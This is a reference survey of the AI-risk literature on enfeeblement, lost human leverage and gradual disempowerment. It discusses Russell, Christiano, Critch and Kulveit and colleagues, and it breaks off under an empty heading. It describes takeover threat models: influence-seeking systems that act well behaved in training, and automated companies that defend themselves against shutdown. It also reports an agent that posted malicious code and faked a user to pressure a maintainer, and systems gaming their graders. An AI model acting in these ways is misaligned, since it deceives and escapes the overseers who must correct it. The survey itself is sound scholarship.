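# Enfeeblement as Lost Leverage in the Gradual Disempowerment Literature

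## Enfeeblement and leverage as two different losses

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge or will through reliance on machines, to the point where people cannot easily take their tasks back. The novelist E. M. Forster based a short story on this worry in 1909, and from about 2019 several AI researchers took it up as a possible result of very capable AI. A long habit of letting machines do things would be enough to cause it, even without a malfunction or a war between people and machines.

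Gradual disempowerment is a related idea about a different loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a slow decline in human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, with no sudden takeover. Earlier essays by the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch had already described people losing control without any one machine seizing it. In these accounts, people lose leverage, which is the influence they have over an institution because it would struggle without them. For example, a company listens to staff it cannot replace, and a government has reason to listen to citizens whose taxes and work it needs.

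Enfeeblement and the loss of leverage have different causes, and either can happen without the other. Writers often combine them into one story in which machines take the jobs, people forget how to do them, and humanity loses control of its future.

### When practice stops

Enfeeblement, the older of the two ideas, has one of its fullest statements in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell begins with the effort needed to keep a civilisation going. More than a hundred billion people have lived, and together they have spent something like a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. This was necessary because knowledge could last only if new people learned it. A manual on bridge-building is no use until somebody has read and understood it. AI offers another way to store knowledge, in a form that can act on its own and might,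 in time, run a civilisation whose inhabitants do not understand it.

When people hand a task to a machine because it does the task well or cheaply, they stop practising and their skill fades. They also have less reason to train successors, since years of study would teach an ability that anyone can already get from the machine. By the time somebody wants to take the task back, everyone depends on the machine, and the people who might have taught the task never learned it. Russell thinks this process will be very hard to reverse once the practical incentive to pass on knowledge has gone.

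Russell's argument applies even to well-designed AI, which might not want people to become enfeebled. Such machines could understand that people value their own competence and refuse to do everything for them, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. But people may overrule the refusal. Russell calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person ruin something everyone shares. It may be pointless for any one student to spend years learning what a machine already knows, but if every student reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Improving the machines would not remove that incentive, so Russell looks for a cultural remedy, a movement that would value ability and independence somewhat as ancient Sparta valued military virtue. He concedes that this would mean reshaping human preferences worldwide, perhaps with help from superintelligent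 machines, so the remedy could itself depend on AI.

That people learn chiefly out of necessity is the premise that most needs defending. Russell defended it in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He pointed out that children who grow up without human society do not take up physics or poetry, so that sort of curiosity must come from culture. Culture rewards learning with grades, applause and Nobel prizes mostly because learning has been useful. If learning were no longer useful, those rewards might decay quickly.

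People sometimes keep learning a skill after machines surpass them at it. Children still join chess clubs, though a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. But chess is fun, whereas the skills whose loss would trap people are more like running a power grid or checking a large body of software, which take years to acquire and which few people study for pleasure. Chess is therefore weak evidence that people would keep learning those skills.

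Russell's students have a choice, at least on paper, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe pressures that take much of it away. A firm that refused to automate would be outcompeted, like a clothing company that kept its manual looms. AI also makes society faster and more complicated, and the only workable way to cope may be to use more AI, so every handover makes it harder to withdraw. Hendrycks et al. think people could end up delegating nearly all intellectual work and eventually physical work too. People would then have little reason to learn anything and would lose their understanding of how civilisation works. Hendrycks et al. compare the result to the film *WALL-E*, as Russell does. They wrote the scenario for a general audience and do not estimate how fast skills would fade or how many people would have to lose them before the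 point of no return.

In the same passage, just before turning to enfeeblement, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a second kind of dependence. They warn that mass unemployment could leave individuals dependent on the owners of AI systems. A laid-off engineer can be in that position even if she remembers everything she ever knew, because the owners no longer need her.

### Displacement and enfeeblement in 2020

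Three years before that overview, Critch and Krueger (2020) had already listed the two problems separately in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which aims to connect technical research with the risk of human extinction. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. ARCHES distinguishes the events that would bring such a technology into the world in a form people could not survive from the social conditions that would make those events more likely. It lists four such conditions: reckless races between developers, economic displacement, enfeeblement, and a breakdown of honest discussion about the danger. Krueger had therefore already drawn the distinction when he co-wrote the 2025 paper.

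Critch and Krueger's account of economic displacement does not require anybody to become less capable. Idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Others follow in mining, oil and forestry, and supply one another with raw materials. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, they write, "humanity would lose its trade leverage for influencing their activities". Even if the companies were not hostile to anyone, their use of resources and their waste could make the planet dangerous for human bodies, and most people would have no means to bid for the preservation of their own species.

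Enfeeblement differs from lost leverage in both cause and danger. Help or interference from AI systems makes people physically or mentally weaker, and their poorer judgement then leads them to mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Critch and Krueger's concern is narrower than Russell's fear that people could never regain control. They worry about how people with impaired judgement might use the control they still have.

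The two losses call for different remedies. To counter enfeeblement, the 2020 paper proposes that societies track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health so that they would notice a widespread decline. It adds that most research on how the internet and media affect health had been observational rather than experimental, which made it hard to base policy on. To counter displacement, it calls for ways of coordinating that would keep people, and AI systems aligned with people, economically relevant. A population could score very well on all the measures of ability and health and still lose its trade leverage.

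Enfeeblement and lost leverage can each cause the other. Critch and Krueger's example of enfeeblement begins with machines replacing most or all human labour, so displacement can cause weakness. In the other direction, Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms who expect machines to take over a task stop paying to develop the human skill, even before the machines can do the work. As the skill declines, the machine becomes the natural choice.

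### Three losses that writers run together

A third change usually comes between enfeeblement and lost leverage. Enfeeblement means people become less able than they were. They can also become less able than machines, which might be called falling behind. They lose leverage when institutions stop needing them.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, combines all three. AI starts to outcompete people in one area of life after another, until a tipping point where it is no longer worthwhile to rely on people to decide, create, care for others or lead. Gradual deskilling may follow, in which people lose abilities they had taken for granted, such as critical thinking. This sequence is plausible, and in it people lose their skills last, after others have stopped relying on them. The order is similar in Russell's account, where his students give up learning only once it has no practical use. In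 both accounts, enfeeblement looks more like a result of people no longer being needed than the cause of it.

Each loss can also occur without the other. A chess grandmaster today plays far worse than the program on her phone, but her own skill has not declined. In Forster's 1909 story, *The Machine Stops*, people are enfeebled but still needed. They live inside a Machine that provides everything and that they no longer understand, and their engineering knowledge has decayed into ritual. Russell quotes a speech in which the hero, Kuno, compares people to blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries and adds, "if it could work without us, it would let us die". Kuno also mourns the decline of human bodies and wills, but on his account people are alive because the Machine cannot yet run without them, and their loss of skill has not changed that.

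Surveys of AI risk tend to make this distinction, at least in how they categorize risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has separate entries for enfeeblement, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, places cognitive enfeeblement under loss of human agency and puts inequality and worsening employment in a separate category. Unemployment also differs from lost leverage, since people may keep their jobs but lose their bargaining power, or live comfortably without either.

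*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses that comfortable case. People might remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority throughout, while permanently losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The paper counts the loss as permanent only if the influence and every realistic means of restoring it are gone. Skill matters most to restoration, because people who have lost their influence but still know how to farm, build and govern have much more to start again with than enfeebled people do.

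### The cost of doing without people

The idea behind leverage has a long history in sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Richard Emerson argued that one party has power over another to the extent that the second relies on the first for something it values. The arithmetic example below makes this idea precise enough to separate leverage from skill. The example is this reference's own and does not appear in the works above.

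Suppose that the workers in a firm produce output worth *v* and earn *w*, and that a machine able to do the same work would cost *c*. If the workers all leave, the employer can give up the output and lose *v*, or bring in the machine and pay *c*. A sensible employer takes the cheaper course, so the departure costs min(*v*, *c*), the smaller of the two figures. The employer also saves the wages. Doing without the workers therefore costs

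min(*v*, *c*) − *w*,

and this amount measures their leverage.

| Case | Output *v* | Wage *w* | Machine *c* | Cost of doing without the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 150 | 40 |
| Skill falls | 80 | 60 | 150 | 20 |
| Skill intact, machine gets cheaper | 100 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Skill intact, machine cheaper still | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

At first, the machine is too expensive to replace the workers. Losing them would cost the employer 40, so that is the most they can threaten. If they become less skilled and their output drops to 80, the loss they can threaten falls to 20. Here enfeeblement reduces leverage, which is why the two are easy to confuse.

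In the third row, the workers still produce 100. The machine costs 65, more than their wage of 60, so the employer keeps them on. Jobs, pay and output are unchanged, so tracking only those would miss the drop in leverage from 40 to 5. Workers who could once have held out for any wage up to 100 would now be replaced if they asked for more than 65. The machine only has to be for sale to have this effect, even if the employer never uses it. Kulveit and colleagues have the same effect in mind when they write of unions "losing leverage because of the presence of AI alternatives".

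At a machine price of 50, the employer's cost of losing the workers becomes negative, so replacing them saves money. They could keep their jobs by accepting a wage of 45, which would bring that cost back up to 5, but the machine's price would then determine their wage.

A machine that is better than workers at everything reduces their leverage only if the employer can run it at a profit. Suppose the machine now produces output worth 130 against the workers' 100. If it costs 150, the employer would lose 20 by running it and will not buy it, so the workers keep their leverage of 40. If the price falls to 100, the machine makes a profit of 30, compared with 40 from the workers, and their leverage shrinks to 10. A cheap enough machine can ruin workers' bargaining position even if it is no better than they are.

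The formula is crude because it covers one employer, counts only money, and ignores the expense and delay of switching and any law that protects jobs. It also describes the whole workforce leaving together, as in a strike. One worker's departure costs the firm very little if somebody else will do the job for the same pay. People also have influence as voters, customers, owners and soldiers, where *v* and *c* have no explicit values. Much of the debate in the later literature is about whether the same logic holds in those roles.

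### What alignment covers

"Alignment" has a narrow sense and a wide one in this debate, and people use both in the same arguments. The narrow sense concerns one piece of technology. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), defines AI alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. The simplest case is single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what its one user or owner wants. That user or owner may be a company or a ministry, if it is united enough for the system to treat it as a single person. Critch and Krueger also name the harder arrangements, in which several people share one system, one person directs several systems, or many people and many systems deal with one another at once.

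Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in the wide sense, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, whether that system is a computer program, an economy or a state. They describe today's "societal systems," such as economies and states, as fairly aligned, but explain that they don't mean these systems are just or satisfy everybody.

Alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent either loss. In Russell's argument, people stop learning even though their machines are designed to benefit them. In the arithmetic above, the machine that costs 50 may do exactly what the employer asks, and it would be a poor substitute for the workers if it did not. The workers lose their leverage because the machine works properly and belongs to somebody else. Critch says about half of his motivation for writing his 2020 essay was a similar concern, that progress on single-single alignment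 will not be enough to keep humanity safe.

### The main texts by date

- March 2019: Paul Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*, on losing control of society without a takeover.
- 2019: Russell, *Human Compatible*, on the end of the incentive to learn.
- June 2020: Critch and Krueger, with displacement and enfeeblement as separate conditions.
- November 2020: Critch, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, on the limits of single-single alignment.
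- March 2021: Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, on automated companies that come to need nobody.
- June 2023: Hendrycks and colleagues, on competition, automation and the slide into dependence.
- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues, on influence over the economy, culture and states.
- March 2025: Krook, on the decline of human autonomy and skill.
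- January 2026: *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots.
- August 2026: *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, including the 2025 paper's.
- October 2026: *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, on lasting disempowerment as an outcome distinct from extinction.

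## Christiano and Critch on control lost without a takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that AI catastrophe would more likely unfold slowly, with AI already at work across business and government, than in the familiar way, with a powerful and malicious system surprising its makers and quickly overpowering everyone else. Two years later, Andrew Critch published several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is responsible. Neither account depends on people losing skills, which makes both early steps away from the worry about lost skill. Christiano and Critch reasoned from the machine learning of the time, ordinary economics and invented cases, and neither offered measurements.

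Christiano was forecasting what would happen if people failed to solve "intent alignment", which is alignment in the narrow sense. The cheap machine in the earlier arithmetic is a different case because it does just what the employer asks. In the comments under his essay, Christiano said he thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Getting what can be measured

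Christiano gives the example of trying to get a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. The persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever will move him. Both methods work for any goal whose success can be measured quickly and clearly. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder. The answer depends on whether her victory would bring about the kind of society he wants, and the helper can't quickly tell whether she has helped him well. She has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well.

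Reducing reported crime is likewise easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping people live well. Institutions already tend to pursue the goals that are easier to measure. Christiano argued that machine learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, would make this tendency much stronger because it can test far more strategies than people can. He wrote that people thinking and talking about the future they want are currently a powerful force in steering society, but that this force would weaken relative to trial-and-error methods as those methods improved.

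People would try to keep control by choosing proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A proxy works for a while and then comes apart from the goal:

- A company earns profit by giving customers what they want, until manipulating customers and capturing regulators pays better.
- A police force brings down complaints by making people safer, and later by hiding its failures and coercing those who complain.
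- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect.

At first, people could repair the damage by noticing the manipulation, then improving the measure or banning the worst practices. As the economy grew more complicated, however, problems would become too hard for people to diagnose by reasoning, and the repairs would also need trial and error. Suppose a regulator buys an AI system to detect firms that manipulate their customers, and trains it to raise the share of customers who say they feel protected. Firms can raise that share by manipulating customers more skilfully, so the new measure also fails to track the goal. Christiano thought millions of systems, each pursuing some simple goal, would eventually oppose large attempts at reform.

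Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone recognised the failure. Many people would feel that something was wrong, and populist movements might push for poorly aimed reforms. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would have good reasons to disagree, because people would be getting richer for a while, and the purposes that AI systems served might not look much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. He called this "going out with a whimper".

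Bob's judgement is as good at the end of this story as at the beginning, so he has not become enfeebled. He has fallen behind because the persuasion aimed at him has improved. He still has some leverage, at least on paper, because the company needs his money, the police need him not to complain, and the legislator needs his vote. He does not use it because he cannot tell when he should, or because somebody has already talked him out of it. People in Christiano's story can therefore lose their influence over institutions that still depend on them.

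### Systems that seek influence

The other half of the essay, "going out with a bang", is about systems that try to gain influence for themselves. Christiano compared them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which tend to spread unless something holds them back. Machine learning generates an enormous number of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and keeps those that score well in training. Once some of these policies understand the world, one that seeks influence will score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. When a reader said years later that this sounded circular, Christiano gave the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that a good training score will lead to paperclips, score well for that reason, and so be kept.

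Christiano worried that AI systems might seek influence because a wide variety of goals would lead them to, while the goal their designers intended is a narrow target. One reason for comfort was that training changes successful policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to behave well. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

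Screening would be difficult, since giving more influence to systems that seem well behaved rewards *seeming* well behaved. Early on, the influence-seekers would mostly be useful, selling good services and giving sensible advice, though occasionally an automated company would steal money and disappear. Eventually, society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures, and the influence-seekers would have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from cooperating. People could also lose control quietly, with leaders keeping their titles until one day nobody carried out a military order.

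The older worry about dependence is relevant here. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large and expensive effort to rely less on brittle machines. A population that could still run its farms and power stations by hand would have a better chance of recovering, so losing those skills could make a collapse permanent even though it did not cause the collapse.

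Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate and bind themselves. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the forum, replied that many military commanders seized power during China's warlord era without any elaborate agreement. Ngo thought the answer depended on whether each system had roughly the power of a company or of a country. When he reread the essay about a year later, he lowered his confidence in the scenario because it did not say what the failing systems would actually do, or whether they would need control of the armed forces. This complaint is fair, because Christiano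 explains step by step how proxies fail but mostly assumes the point of no return in the sudden collapse.

### Whether partly aligned AI would repair the damage

Carl Shulman, who has also written on AI risk, raised a more damaging objection to the slow half. He thought that people could not keep steadily losing control while AI mostly did what they wanted. If the AI were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control over the future. He expected one extreme or the other, although he could imagine a patchwork in which AI took over some states while other states kept control of their AI. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly argued that people could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning,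 so he somewhat expected the slow problem to solve itself.

The disagreement is about whether people could check the help they received. A commenter called SoerenMind replied to Shulman that a somewhat aligned system might also aim at the wrong thing when people set it to work on alignment, and that people could safely rely on it only where they could verify its answers. In that case, SoerenMind argued, supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. This fits Christiano's account of repairs that need proxies of their own. It does not refute Shulman's objection, because some harms, such as those from a feed built to maximise clicks, are much easier to see than others.

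Shulman's argument has another gap, which is that the "people" it refers to don't all have the same interests. A click-maximising feed makes money for its owner, who may also own the AI that could fix it. Good repair tools would not help much if those who wanted the feed fixed could not make the owner use them.

Christiano largely accepted that the slow phase might be short. He told Shulman that he expected a robot takeover to follow soon, perhaps about a year after things went off the rails, and that the slow half of the essay was misleading in this respect. He had concentrated on it because he thought it covered the last period when anyone could still prevent disaster. In a later clarification, which another commenter quoted under the essay, he added that misaligned power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Read with these comments, the essay is further from the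 2025 idea of gradual disempowerment than its first half suggests, because Christiano's slow loss of control leads up to a takeover and the later idea doesn't involve one.

Other readers asked why AI should make any of this worse. Tobias Baumann wrote that organisations already chase what they can measure, and that societies usually keep the resulting harm in check to some extent. Another commenter, Zvi, asked whether the essay simply described current events. Christiano answered that machine learning in practice mostly meant trying many things and doing more of what worked. He agreed that this was not a general or necessary feature of AI, so his argument would weaken if later systems could pursue hard-to-measure goals as well as easy-to-measure ones.

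The best counterexample came from a user called grue_slinky, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. He used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. In grue_slinky's view, people try a new method on everything, notice where it gives foolish answers, and stop using it there. grue_slinky also asked why the damage was not already obvious, given the amount of machine learning that companies had deployed by the end of the 2010s.

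Dantzig could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was absurd, and he was free to ignore the advice. The failures Christiano describes are harder to spot because they affect the evidence people would use to spot them. A customer manipulated into contentment, for example, will report that she is content. The critic's question about timing is harder to answer. One person replied that the argument applied only once AI was responsible for a very large part of the economy, probably more than 90%. If so, the absence of damage in 2019 counts for little against Christiano, but nobody could properly test his forecast until AI already had that share. Others thought social media feeds were early evidence. Russell has argued that the feeds make users more predictable, since predictable people are easier to satisfy.

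### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano returned to the subject before a much larger audience at the Hinton Lectures, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) lists three evenings, 9 to 11 November, on alignment, oversight and international coordination. Christiano began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as explaining that in a takeover, AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" as humans do today, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

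A week later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. By then, he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not reporting the board's views (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

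Christiano opened with sudden takeover in 2026, though in 2019 he had tried to draw attention away from it. He had allowed for this change in the earlier essay, where he described AI spread broadly through society but warned that with fast enough progress his expectations would come closer to the "caricature" he was criticising. He now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, which would leave little time for companies and police forces to drift away from their purposes.

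The argument about measurement has survived, though its setting has changed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the concern that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for the real help people want, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project and created a fake user to pressure its maintainer. According to Patel's summary of the interview, better graders and fixes for the tricks that earn a high score without doing the task should help for the next few generations of models. In the 2019 essay, improving the proxies also worked only for a while, but society made those repairs, whereas developers now make them while training a model.

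People's difficulty in understanding their situation also carries over. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, a person on the street might not know whether AI, the government or the technology companies had caused the trouble. People would then struggle to use even the power they still had.

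According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the rapid progress ahead. This hope echoes Shulman's objection from 2019, when he expected people with fairly aligned AI to use it in this way as a matter of course. Christiano's estimates suggest that he is far less confident than Shulman was that it will work.

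### The walk to the restaurant

Christiano's slow scenario depends on flawed goals, and his sudden one depends on systems that seek influence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch described a different cause, the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to run its course no matter which people or machines carry out the steps.

Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route for everyone, but who is at the front may change. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's. Critch thought the same could be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company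 might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the arrangement that drives it.

Critch suggested looking for the control loop that keeps such a process going, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. In an economy, the loop is competition. Faster and cheaper ways of producing things replace slower ones, which may include human labor. Critch did not want readers to think of the process as having intentions, and he did not think all such processes were bad. For instance, he supported a proposal for competing private regulators of AI because their competition might protect society.

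War is a simpler case than the economy. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack with annihilation. In one version of Critch's story, the system malfunctions, retaliates automatically, and kills everyone. In another, a team of people makes the decision, but the faulty system misinforms them, and they follow their public instructions with the same result. Putting people in the loop changes who fires the weapons but keeps the practice of deterring threats with threats, which made a false alarm deadly.

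### The production web

Critch's main example is the production web, an imagined network of automated companies. In the first version, AI researchers publish a method for combining language processing with planning, and technology companies turn it into an assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Soon the assistant manages staff directly, handling some of the conflicts between them, and replaces managers at every level, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that do not use it fall behind.

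The most automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities then trade with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a network that can run without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers retire with very generous packages. Waiting for banks run by people wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors without a useful paper trail.

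For a while, people do very well, because the companies sell them abundant goods at very low prices. This also makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since antitrust law in the story judges harm by its effect on consumers. Company boards become unsure whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for their basic needs, so the companies no longer have to appease anybody. Less and less of what they do benefits people, and their activity gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

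Critch then retells the story with some of the parts changed:

| Version | Jobs that go first | Banks | Governments | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | Companies abandon them for digital currencies | Cannot follow what the companies are doing | Human extinction |
| 1b | Engineers | As in 1a | As in 1a | Human extinction |
| 1c | Managers | Some automate and keep the companies' business | Demand detailed reports, but looser countries attract the companies | Human extinction |

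The versions end the same way because the same competition drives all of them. The order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs doesn't matter, as long as somebody eventually automates both. Banks automate or lose business to others that have, so the companies get fast banking either way. Version 1c covers politics most fully, because governments in it do notice the problem and respond. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. People who ask their governments to shut the web down learn that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

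Critch invented these stories and chose their shared ending. He more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that readers who could easily imagine the stories were probably finding the market forces behind them realistic. The repetition shows that the outcome does not depend on a few particular details, but not how strong real competition would be or whether enough countries would agree to resist it together. Critch himself cited research on companies that race to the top on safety as well as to the bottom, with patterns that vary by industry.

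A faster version, 1d, shows especially clearly that people can lose control while they are happy. Automated organisations that earn money by brokering deals spread through the economy in a few months. By the end of the first year, one of them is building free solar-powered homes fast enough to house about a billion people within their children's lifetimes. It gives existing homeowners cars and yachts so they will not push for regulation. In the second year, it and two other organisations begin covering the planet with factories.

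Critch proposed two kinds of remedy and thought both were arguably necessary. Developers could make sure that every AI system and company had strong preferences against pushing humanity aside. Societies could also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, although he admitted that somebody still had to work out what "tolerable" would mean in each industry. He and Christiano disagreed about whether companies whose AI faithfully served its owners could form a production web at all, which a later section discusses.

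Critch's 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks, written with Russell, sorts them by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they mean to cause it. The production web falls in the category where many people contribute and nobody in particular is accountable. In 2024 Critch used the phrase "industrial dehumanization" for the gradual removal of people from industry until the economy no longer supports human life. He gave it as a reason for working on AI in health care, an industry that exists to keep people alive.

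### Why companies had to appease anyone

The word "appease" is important in the production web story because a company appeases people who can harm it. Critch's companies escape that harm in stages. They stop needing human workers, then they leave the financial system through which officials could watch them, and finally they defend their facilities so well that nobody can shut them down. People keep some leverage until the last stage, but they also grow more dependent on the companies, so by Emerson's reasoning about power the advantage passes to the companies. Critch had written of lost "trade leverage" in 2020, but the 2021 stories explain much more fully how people might lose it.

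Christiano's essay adds the problem of institutions shaping what people believe, which the companies in Critch's scenario barely need to do. If an institution becomes good enough at shaping beliefs, customers and voters can remain essential to it and still fail to influence it. Measures that keep people economically necessary would not protect them from this.

Neither Christiano nor Critch explains why institutions served people tolerably well in the first place. Christiano begins with human deliberation steering society but does not say what makes companies and ministries respond to it, so Baumann's and Zvi's questions are hard to answer from his essay alone. Companies pursued measurable profit long before machine learning, and many still sold people things they wanted. Critch's companies also begin by making useful goods, but he does not say what had tied production to human welfare, beyond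 hinting that firms once had to keep people content. Without an account of that tie, it is hard to judge how far automation would loosen it or which institutions would drift first.

In a 2019 comment on Christiano's essay, Jan Kulveit suggested a reason for careful optimism. Human values might combine easily measured goals with a complex understanding of the world, in which case proxies could capture more of those values than Christiano feared. In 2025, Kulveit and five co-authors proposed that institutions had served people largely because they could not run without them.

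## The 2025 argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that because institutions ran on human work, thought and cooperation, those that failed people badly enough eventually failed too. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) condensed the case in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They ran no experiments and reasoned from history and the incentives of firms, officials and private people.

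### The six claims

The argument has six claims, which come to this in plain words:

1. Societal systems such as governments and markets mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, and the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both supports weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
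4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Readers can already observe that governments and markets give many people much of what they want, and that they influence one another. The claims about drift, harmful rewards and final powerlessness are predictions. The claim about the two supports is an explanation of the past, and the argument depends mainly on it. If elections, courts and public opinion would have kept governments decent no matter who did the work, machines could take over most jobs and governments would stay decent. The predicted drift follows only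 if dependence on people did much to keep these systems serving them, and if deliberate steering cannot do so alone.

Kulveit and colleagues make this claim with varying strength. In their summary, they call the match between institutions and human interests "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". When discussing states, they credit human involvement with most of the match, and elsewhere they suggest only that it may matter more than elections do. The weakest version is easier to defend, but it does not establish the conclusion, because elections might then be enough by themselves to keep states serving people.

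### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate steering "explicit control." People exercise it when they vote, strike, boycott companies, lobby for regulation or refuse to work in industries they dislike. In culture, they exercise it by running schools, writing criticism and moderating what others publish. All of this requires people to notice a problem, know roughly what they want, and act together.

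Implicit alignment does not require anyone to vote for an arrangement or even understand it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, truck drivers and baristas all did their jobs, mostly for their own reasons, and she can pay for it because somebody finds her work useful. Similar mechanisms exist in governments and cultures. A government that recruits its soldiers from the population cannot treat that population too badly, and a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear along with them.

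David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, put the idea more bluntly in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 21 August 2025. He thinks people have never had much control over their civilisation, and that this has been tolerable because civilisation runs on people, so they could not be left behind whatever direction history took.

Implicit alignment is hard to see because it has always been present. Every army, workforce and audience so far has consisted of people, so historians cannot compare these states with one that ran without human labour. The closest they have are partial cases such as rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens.

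Dependence on people has not guaranteed them good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide while relying on human labour. They argue that dependence still set a limit, because a system that could not support basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit can be very low. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, who received little more than the means to keep working because they could not leave. Workers who are hard to replace gain influence only if they can also withhold their work, and that freedom came partly from laws and political struggles.

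This supports the 2025 argument's claim that strikes and similar tools lose force once nobody needs the strikers. But it also means that deliberate political action did something dependence could not do alone, so explicit control has a better record than the paper's strongest wording suggests.

### Living well without steering, and not living well

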